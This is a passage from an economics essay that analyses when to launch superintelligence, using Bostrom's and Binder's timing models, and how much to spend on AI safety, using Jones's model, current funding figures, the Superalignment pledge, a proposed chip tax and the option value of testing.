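The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem with losses. His 2009 "dismal theorem" was about climate change, but it applies to any disaster whose worst outcomes people cannot rule out. Suppose γ is 2, and future consumption has a 1% chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a 0.01% chance of falling to a hundredth, and so on, with each tenfold fall a hundred times less likely than the one before. An extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at a tenth of today's level and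 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. Each tenfold fall therefore adds the same amount to the expected value of an extra unit saved for the future. Because the series of falls never ends, the total is infinite, so society should give up almost everything now to have slightly more in the worst case.

William Nordhaus replied that this happens only under special conditions. The probability of a disaster must fall slowly enough as its severity increases, and utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and no society behaves that way.

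The second condition looks especially weak. When γ is 2, the standard formula gives negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that most people in the world would be better off dead, which is plainly false. The formula works reasonably well near the incomes it was fitted to but poorly near zero, so its predictions about people a thousand times richer than today's Americans are somewhat suspect too.

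Weitzman suggested that society could avoid the infinity by placing a finite value on its own survival, though he warned that the answer would then depend heavily on that value. For AI, economists can start from the value of a statistical life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses it to calculate a budget for safety. Weitzman's warning still applies to severe outcomes short of extinction, because an analyst who leaves out the worst few percent of them may leave out most of the expected loss.

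## Whether a larger upside calls for more caution or less

In the simplest case, the size of AI's upside has no bearing on how long to wait for it. When there is more to gain, each year of delay forgoes more, which is why people who expect a great deal from AI often want it soon. But a catastrophe would also destroy more, and the two effects cancel out.

### Why the upside cancels out

Let $V$ be the upside and $P(t)$ the chance of catastrophe if developers launch a powerful AI $t$ years from now. Safety work lowers $P(t)$ over time, but each year of waiting loses a share δ of the upside, for example because some people die before they can benefit. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, launching at time $t$ has an expected value of

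$$(1-P(t))\,V\,e^{-\delta t}.$$

Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as

$$\frac{-P'(t)}{1-P(t)} > \delta.$$

The left side is the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success, and the right side is the yearly percentage loss from waiting. $V$ cancels because it multiplies the value of every launch date equally.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. The best wait is about 3 years if each year of waiting loses 2.5% of the upside, and about 27 years if it loses only 0.01%. The table shows the expected value of each launch date as a percentage of the upside.

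| Launch | Waiting loses 2.5% a year | Waiting loses 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| After 3 years | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| After 10 years | 76.2% | 97.8% |
| After 27 years | 50.9% | 99.7% |

These percentages are the same whether the upside is a cure for one disease or a million years of prosperity. But when the upside is larger, choosing the wrong date loses more. In the middle column, launching now instead of in three years loses 3.3% of the upside, which is a lot if the upside is enormous. That is a reason to estimate the risk and the loss from delay carefully, but not to hurry.

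Money works differently. If society spends $s$ on safety, the expected value is $(1-P(s))V - s$, and the best amount satisfies

$$V\left(-\frac{dP}{ds}\right) = 1.$$

In other words, society should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. $V$ stays in this condition because each dollar spent is the same loss however large the upside is, whereas a year of delay gives up a share of the upside. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the risk starts at 20% and that every $10 billion of safety investment cuts the remaining risk by a tenth.

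| Upside | Best spending on safety | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $71 billion | 9.5% |
| $10 trillion | $289 billion | 0.95% |
| $100 trillion | $508 billion | 0.09% |

The best safety budget grows with the upside, although more slowly. Larger benefits from AI are therefore a reason to spend more on safety, and anyone who cites them as a reason to spend less is mistaken. Someone who objects to delay may still be right, but they need evidence about δ and how fast the risk would fall.

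### If future people count

How much is lost by delay depends heavily on whose interests count. An impersonal view counts possible future people as well as those alive now. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like the strongest possible argument for haste on this view. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

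Bostrom then drew the opposite conclusion, that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. How long to wait depends on the share of the total that delay loses, and this share is small even at ten trillion lives a second. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only about a billionth of the total. He calculated that cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

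Even this view doesn't imply waiting forever. If δ is one in a billion and the risk again falls from 20% by a fifth each year, the best wait is about 79 years. By then the risk would be roughly 1 in 220 million, and another year of safety work would gain less than the delay would lose.

That calculation assumes humanity survives the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a 2021 model by Binder that adds the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, wipes out humanity first. Binder assumes that a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would end those dangers. Under that assumption, society should wait until the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

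If other causes carry a 0.1% risk each year, and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, society should launch when the risk from AI reaches about 1%. A government that fears for its own survival, perhaps because it expects a nuclear attack, might put its yearly risk at 1% instead and launch when the risk from AI is about 9%. That would be rational for the government, but it would mean taking about nine times the risk that is best for humanity. Nobody knows the background risk well enough to settle on 0.1%. The size of the upside does not enter the model, which only maximizes the chance of a good outcome.

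### If only people alive now count

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now. In principle it could also count people who will exist later, but a decision as large as when to launch AI would change who meets whom and which children are born, so almost no future person could complain that the decision had made them worse off.

Waiting does much more harm on this view because people who die in the meantime lose everything AI could have given them. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who holds the view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. In February 2026 he quantified that choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

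He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, their yearly risk of death might stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching increases expected lifespan if

$$(1-P)\times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

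The 97% figure is easy to misread because it compares launching now with never launching. The answer is very different when Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves. The table shows the best delay in his basic model.

| Risk falls each year by | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
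| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The table lists 31 years where the paper prints 14.3, because a reader found the mistake and Bostrom's formula gives 31. By this test, launching at a 95% risk is better than never launching, but if safety improves by 10% a year, people should wait more than 15 years, until the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waits are longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because very fast progress soon finishes the work and very slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting.

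The table probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but the 170,000 daily deaths he also reports amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rates differ because most people die late in life. Over three years, about 7% of people would die at his constant rate, compared with about 2.3% at the actual rate. If we use the actual rate and let it rise slowly as today's population ages, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about ten years instead of eight months.

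People also differ widely from the average. If a 20% risk falls by a fifth each year, as in the earlier example, the best wait for an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year is about five months. For a 20-year-old whose yearly chance of dying averages 0.15%, it is about 15 years. Bostrom points out that sick and poor people also have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favor launching sooner.

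### Why a better life stops mattering beyond a point

Bostrom's later models discount the future by 3% a year, which shrinks the value of very long lives. Forty expected years are then worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 only about 33. The largest risk worth taking to launch rather than never launch falls from 97% to 44%.

He also supposes that AI would make life better, not just longer. This does shorten the best wait, because the simple cancellation no longer holds exactly. Waiting preserves a few more years of ordinary life even if the launch later fails, and those years matter less when the life on offer is much better. But the effect soon levels off. The table gives the best wait with 3% discounting, a current risk of 50%, and safety that improves by 10% a year.

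| Life after a successful launch is | Best wait |
|---|---|
| As good as now | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| Infinitely good | 3.6 years |

The last row follows from a limit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. However good the prize is, an immediate launch is best only if the present risk is below

$$\frac{m+\rho}{m+\rho+r}$$

where $m$ is the yearly death rate, ρ is the discount rate and $r$ is the rate at which the risk falls. Here the limit is 34%. It is what the simple waiting condition gives when δ equals $m+\rho$. Once the prize is large enough, the present hardly matters, and the only aim left is to maximize the chance of getting the prize.

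Discounting can also lengthen or shorten the best wait. It favors waiting if life after AI is no better than now, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life. If life would be ten times better, discounting favors getting the improvement sooner, and in the example above a 3% rate cuts the best wait from about nine years to four. Adding diminishing marginal utility for extra years of life makes the waits somewhat longer but doesn't change the overall pattern.

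### When to take the pause

Bostrom's most practical conclusion is that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks they should build a capable enough system quickly and then pause before using it widely, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk from launching today would be 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could build the system immediately instead of waiting five years, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

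This result depends on the assumed rates. In the scenario, four months of work with the finished system reduce the risk by 30%, while the five years before it reduce it by only 23%. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for this pattern but no measurements. If early research matters more than he assumes, or the finished system is too dangerous to study safely, the case for hurrying through the early years is much weaker.

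He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push development into secret military programs, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. For these reasons, he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy.

### Objections and replies

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, where some readers took its 97% threshold as a recommendation. He replied that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading. The threshold is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy under the paper's assumptions. It ignores how the gains are spread and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth.

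Many readers objected that the paper ignores future generations. One argued that choosing a person-affecting view settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view on its own. He considers it one part of a more plausible combination of moral views, and thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He is probably right about governments, though they also plan for nuclear waste that will be dangerous for centuries, so they give future people some weight.

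Even a little concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. Another reader reran the basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. People's expected remaining lifespan drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. That looks like a very good trade for anyone who cares at all about what happens after their own death.

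In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the risks. This justifies the analysis but not the comparison with surgery, because a patient risks only their own life, while a developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's. People also differ in what they have to gain, so an average gain can't substitute for their consent.

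The assumption of a 1,400-year life also drew criticism, and Bostrom conceded that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. A more serious problem is that the benefit might not reach everyone. If one person in ten received the treatments and the rest lived as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would still be 77%, even though the nine in ten who gained nothing would have no reason to accept any risk.

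The forum reader Jan Kulveit objected that counting healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors a later launch and concern for aging parents an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel. He deferred the wish for humanity to survive to a future paper on the impersonal view. That seems like the wrong place for it, because people alive today have this wish.

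The evidence on how strong this wish is is mixed. Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, but many more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Häggström expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, Bostrom's model misrepresents the interests it is supposed to measure.

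### When a larger upside does favor speed

A larger upside favors speed when the same chance won't be available later. If the choice is now or never, and a future without AI is worth $S$, launching is better whenever the risk is below $1 - S/V$. This limit rises toward 100% as $V$ grows, which is how Bostrom reaches 97%. Now-or-never choices are rare, since a company that holds back a model for three months can normally release it afterward. But Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could harden into a permanent ban, and a rival or a deadline could close off an opportunity. If each year of waiting brought a 2% chance of losing AI forever, δ in the first example would rise from 2.5% to 4.5%, and the best wait would fall from three years to about nine months.

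The choice is also effectively between launching now and never launching if delay doesn't improve safety, because the odds will be no better next year. The size of the upside can then determine which option is better. In Bostrom's model, with 3% discounting, no safety progress and a 50% risk, never launching is best if life after AI would be as good as now, but launching at once is best if it would be twice as good. A proposal for a pause should therefore explain what researchers would do with the time and how much that would lower the risk.

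Faster development can also be safer when waiting is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish state risk, which lasts as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which comes from the change to a new technology. Suppose the world faces a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that a more advanced technology would prevent. The total risk is 18% if that technology takes 20 years to arrive, but under 10% if it takes ten. Hurrying lowers this state risk, but it doesn't reduce the transition risk from launching an unsafe AI and may well increase it.

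The kind of benefit matters more here than its size. As in Jones's model, longer lives count for much more than greater wealth, but they are a weaker reason to hurry if medicine improves without superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people alive today could expect to live that long.

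## How much money to spend on safety

Society has to put a price on human lives and estimate how much risk each dollar removes before it can spend on safety up to the point where the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones uses the value of a statistical life as the price and, in the main calculation, counts only people alive today.

### From the value of a life to a budget

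If a life is valued at $10 million, sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. The American economy produces about $85,000 per person a year, so removing a 1% risk that everyone will die is worth more than a year of the country's output. If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, the country could spread the cost over that time, which Jones calculates as about 5% of gross domestic product a year. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a budget, because it is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

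Jones uses Covid-19 to show that people make sacrifices on this scale. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people avoided shops, travel and workplaces. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so Jones suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that a country can bear such a cost, but it is little evidence of the right amount. The 4% sacrifice protected against deaths beyond those in the 0.3% risk, which happened anyway, and nobody can count exactly how many more there would have been. The sacrifice was also short, and Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount. In 2020, Jones and two colleagues used an early estimated death rate of 0.44% to calculate that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

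### Jones's model

In the model, a planner chooses what share $s$ of GDP to spend on safety each year for $T$ years. At the end of that time, either a catastrophe kills everyone or the danger passes. The chance of catastrophe is

$$P(s) = P_0\left[(1-f) + f(1-h)^{Ts}\right]$$

where $P_0$ is the risk with no spending, $f$ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and $h$ is the share of that removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, $P_0$ is 1%, $f$ and $h$ are both one-half, and the danger comes after ten years.

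Money spent on safety is money people cannot consume. With γ at 2, the best budget satisfies

$$K(1-h)^{Ts} = \frac{1}{(1-s)^2}, \qquad K = -T\ln(1-h)\,f\,P_0\,W.$$

The left side is the benefit of one more dollar of safety spending, and $K$ is the benefit of the first dollar. The right side is the value of a dollar to people who have already given up a share $s$ of their income. $W$ is the value of the rest of an average life, measured in years of consumption. For a 40-year-old American, that value is ten million dollars, or about 180 years of consumption. If the danger comes ten years later, that person has 30 years left instead of 40, which lowers $W$ to 135, and discounting by 1% a year lowers it further to 122.

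With the baseline numbers, $K$ is 10 × 0.693 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or 4.23, so the first dollar buys $4.23 worth of safety. Once spending reaches 15.8% of GDP, another dollar buys only $1.41 worth. A dollar of consumption is also worth $1.41 at that point, because people have less to consume. The planner therefore stops at 15.8%, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

That answer cannot be right on the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output and removes a third of a percentage point of risk, but the opening calculation values removing a full point at only about 1.2 years of output. The error arises because the formula measures spending against ten years of output but the value of life in single years of consumption. In matching units, $W$ is 12.2, the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero. As a quick check, according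 to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person and would cost $85,000.

The table gives the best yearly spending as a share of GDP, first as Jones published it and then with matching units.

| Change from the baseline | Published | Matching units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
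| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 2.7% |

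Some of the patterns in the published column are sound. For example, more effective spending can lower the best budget because less money is needed. Even in the published figures, the model's best budget is zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if money is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs just as widely. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. In a rough recalculation with matching units, the best budget would be zero in about 85%.

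A larger risk justifies more spending. In matching units, the best budget for a 10% risk over the decade is 15.8% of GDP. Jones also ran simulations with risks from 0% to 10%, for which the published average budget is 20.7% of GDP. With matching units, the best budget would still be zero in about half of those simulations. But a planner who had to choose one budget for the whole range should spend about 5% of GDP, because the spending prevents enough harm in the other half to justify the waste.

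### How much safety a dollar buys

Some widely quoted advice is based on the published model. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones's remark that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The correction undermines the 1% figure, at least for a risk of 1%, but the remark may well still be true.

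A simpler calculation gives the break-even point without the model. Removing one percentage point of the risk that everyone dies is worth $100,000 to each of 340 million Americans, or $34 trillion in total. A $100 billion program is therefore worth its cost if it lowers that risk by 0.003 percentage points, or about one in 34,000. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only one in 90,000, which is not enough. If safety spending is three times as productive as Jones assumes, the program is worthwhile.

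Nobody knows safety productivity to within even a factor of 100. In the invented example in the previous section, where every $10 billion cut the remaining risk by a tenth, the first dollars were almost 900 times as productive as in Jones's baseline. That may be far too high, but Jones's formula probably understates how productive small budgets are. It treats the first billion dollars as hardly more useful than the thousandth billion, whereas researchers normally do the most promising work first.

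Money also might not help at all. A large budget is useful only if there is enough good work to fund, and the important discoveries may depend on a few unusual people or on access to AI systems that don't exist yet. Some safety work also makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer.

### Where the risk estimates come from

Most estimates of the risk come from asking people. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or something similarly bad, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and the averages were above 10%. None of the questions was about the next ten years. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% a decade, but many researchers would expect most of the danger to come soon after AI surpasses people.

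Other groups give much lower answers. In the 2022 tournament where superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, their median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while AI experts' was 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. The superforecasters' mistake about mathematics is a reason to trust them less about how capable AI will become, but it is weak evidence about whether capable AI will kill people. Researchers who build AI know more about the technology, but they have no record of predicting disasters, and those who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

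The next table applies the corrected formula to this range of estimates, with the tournament's figures spread evenly over the years to 2100. The middle column uses Jones's assumption about safety productivity. The last column shows the result if $1 trillion, instead of a whole year's GDP, removes half of the removable risk.

| Risk over ten years | Best yearly spending, Jones's productivity | Best yearly spending, $1 trillion removes half |
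|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4% (AI experts in the tournament) | 0 | 0.8% of GDP |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 0 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| 10% (close to Hubinger's estimate) | 15.8% | 2.2% |

If safety spending is productive, people who disagree 25-fold about the risk should want budgets that differ only about threefold, so they don't need to settle that disagreement before they start spending. The superforecasters' estimate still gives a budget of zero in both columns, so someone who trusts it would need to believe that safety work is even cheaper to justify spending anything.

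### What the value of a statistical life leaves out

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from small risks, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. A worker who accepts $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death values a life at $10 million. By the same arithmetic, people would pay $1 million each to avoid a 10% risk, but most people don't have $1 million. The figure becomes unreliable for the largest risks. Jones's model partly accounts for this by making each remaining dollar more valuable as people give up more.

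The figure also applies to one person's death in a world that carries on. When a parent dies in an accident at work, their children usually survive and grow up. In an extinction the children die too, along with everything the parent hoped would last, so the usual value is probably too low. It also leaves out future people, as well as catastrophes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. The surveys include those catastrophes, so multiplying their answers by the value of a life mixes two different losses, death and loss of control.

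Counting future people raises the amount worth spending on safety, but it can also make the argument useless to a government. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that if all possible future generations count fully, the present generation should reduce the risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices. Democratic governments cannot adopt that as policy. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. For AI, that conclusion depends on how effectively safety spending reduces the risk, as well as on the value of lives.

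### What people spend now

Philanthropy is the easiest part of safety spending to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total.

The true figure for AI safety is lower. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. The bulletin also includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients.

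Governments publish no combined figure for AI safety spending, but the sums they announce are small. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI do what people intend, had raised over £27 million by late 2026, partly from companies and foundations. Canada contributed $1 million for four research projects, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

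AI companies probably spend more on safety than either, but they rarely say how much. The model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, but this figure is not a measurement. One laboratory's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, but they don't list safety spending separately.

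The companies' joint spending on safety is easier to check. Their AI Safety Fund, which they set up with philanthropists in late 2023, has "over $10 million", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to future computing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes safety spending as close to zero percent of world GDP and calls the underinvestment "colossal". Spending is indeed close to zero percent, since even $1.85 billion is less than 0.002% of world GDP. The underinvestment is probably colossal too, but that is harder to prove. At current spending levels, another $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about one in 3.4 million. Even someone who thinks the total risk is 0.05%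 might expect good research to reduce it by that much.

The field could not, however, absorb hundreds of billions of dollars quickly. If a researcher costs $1 million a year including computing power, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 researchers for a year. Perhaps one or two thousand people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. Even if the philanthropic total tripled every year, it would take nearly five years to reach $310 billion, whereas Jones's planner spends the full amount from the start.

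The field can grow faster than it has, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. A smaller program received 581 applications and funded 33. Not every application is a good project, but funders evidently have not run out of people to consider. Funders can also spend money faster on computing power than on hiring, and Nvidia has pledged $250 million worth of computing power over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

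### Promises to spend a fixed share

Some proposals tie safety spending to the size of the industry. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A share has an advantage over a fixed sum because it grows as AI development does. But the one-third figure doesn't come from a cost-benefit calculation. A smaller share might be enough if safety research is very productive, and a third might achieve little if it isn't. A company could also meet the target by relabeling work it would have done anyway, such as making a chatbot follow instructions better.

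OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI far more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, spread over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the work, who said the team never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and they put more emphasis on testing models under development.

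The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Even if fully kept, the pledge might have been modest. If a company's computing power triples each year, 5% of its 2023 total is less than 0.2% of its total three years later. A useful pledge would specify the total it refers to, set yearly amounts and let an outsider check them. Laws that require minimum shares of computing power also need to define what those shares refer to.

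### Why companies spend too little

A company gains only a small part of what its safety spending is worth. Suppose a laboratory worth $1 trillion could lower the chance of everyone dying by 0.01 percentage points. That would protect $100 million of expected value for its shareholders. At $10 million a life, it would be worth $340 billion to the American public. If the program cost $1 billion, the shareholders would lose money by funding it, even though the public would gain 340 times the cost. Counting the lives of the company's own 5,000 employees would add only $5 million to the company's benefit.

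Companies have commercial reasons to make AI safe. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, and a scandal can bring lawsuits or new rules. These reasons are strongest for failures that are common and easy to trace, and weakest for a one-time disaster after which no lawsuit is possible. Published safety research also helps competitors, so each company would rather use another's results than pay for its own. Countries face a similar temptation, since most of the people an American safety program protects live elsewhere.

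Competition makes this worse. If five laboratories each create a 2% risk, the total is nearly 10%. A laboratory that halves its own risk lowers the total by about one percentage point, but it pays the whole cost and may fall behind. Jones told Gilson that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and the group ends up worse off. Each laboratory tells itself that the race will go on regardless and that it is safer than the others, though only one of them can be the safest.

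*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders' view that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Anthropic's behavior fits that view. Mowshowitz reads its October 2026 filing as a commitment to accept outside evaluators even if other laboratories do not, but to take the other steps in its proposal for slower development only if the whole industry does. A rule or tax that applies to every laboratory removes much of the fear of falling behind.

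### What a tax on AI chips could do

Jones suggests taxing graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. Suppose worldwide sales are $300 billion a year. If a 10% tax reduced sales by 10%, it would raise $27 billion a year, nearly 15 times what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

A tax can also discourage a harmful activity by making those responsible pay for the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists this among three reasons to tax AI, along with compensating people it harms and paying for government oversight. A 1% risk of catastrophe over ten years costs Americans an expected $3.4 trillion a year, 11 times the assumed chip sales. Even the superforecasters' 0.05% would justify a tax of more than half the price of the chips, if the chips caused all of the risk. But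 if Nordhaus is right that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, AI development also brings large benefits to others, which is an argument for a subsidy. The right tax rate depends on both these harms and benefits, and nobody has measured either well for AI.

A chip tax is also a blunt way to correct behavior. A hospital using AI to read scans would pay the same rate as a laboratory training the most dangerous model, and a laboratory that made its models safer would pay no less. A tax on risk would be better, but no government can measure that risk precisely enough to tax it. Gan cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers disagree about how dangerous AI is, because developers who think the danger is small see little reason to be careful.

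The tax looks better as a source of revenue. Faivre and Cen point out that tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. A tax on chips or electricity also avoids having to define AI software. The main danger is that companies may move their data centers to countries without the tax, so it would work best if the countries that make and buy most of the chips adopted it together.

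While chips are scarce, such a tax might hardly slow AI. If memory and packaging limit how many chips manufacturers can make, buyers will still take all of them, and much of the tax will come out of the chipmakers' profits. The tax could then pay for safety research with little delay to AI's benefits, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped it would slow development.

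## Acting before the size of the benefit or the risk is known

A government can change a safety budget or a chip tax the following year, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. When one choice is permanent and the other can be reversed, waiting may be worthwhile because people could learn something that changes the decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping both choices available "option value."

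### What a test is worth

Suppose an AI system brings benefits worth 100 if it is safe. There is a 20% chance that it is unsafe, and launching an unsafe system causes an irreversible loss of 400. The expected value of launching now is

$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 400 = 0.$$

Waiting one period reduces the benefit of a safe system by a tenth, to 90. If a test during that period shows for certain whether the system is safe, the developer launches only if it is, and the expected value is 0.8 × 90, or 72. A test that catches only half of unsafe systems leaves a 10% chance of losing 400, which lowers the expected value to 32. If the developer learns nothing and launches anyway, the expected value is −8.

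Waiting therefore helps only if people learn something and act on it. But even a poor test can be enough. In this example, waiting is better than launching now if the test catches more than a tenth of unsafe systems.

The result also depends on whether the developer can repair a flaw. Suppose a repair takes one more period and reduces the remaining benefit by another tenth. An unsafe system then yields 81 instead of nothing, and the expected value with a perfect test rises to 88.2. The table shows the results for larger benefits when the possible loss stays at 400.

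| Benefit if safe | Launch now | Wait, flaw can't be repaired | Wait, flaw can be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 72 | 88.2 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 720 | 882 |
| 10,000 | 7,920 | 7,200 | 8,820 |

If developers can repair the flaw, waiting is better however large the benefit is, because the higher chance of success more than makes up for the delay. If they cannot, the chance of success stays at 80% and waiting only avoids the loss of 400, so launching now is better once the benefit exceeds 1,000. For people who expect an enormous benefit, whether anyone can fix a flaw therefore matters more than whether a test can detect it.

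That result depends on the loss staying the same. If an unsafe system always caused a loss four times the benefit of a safe one, launching now would be worth nothing however large the benefit, and waiting for the test would always be better.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

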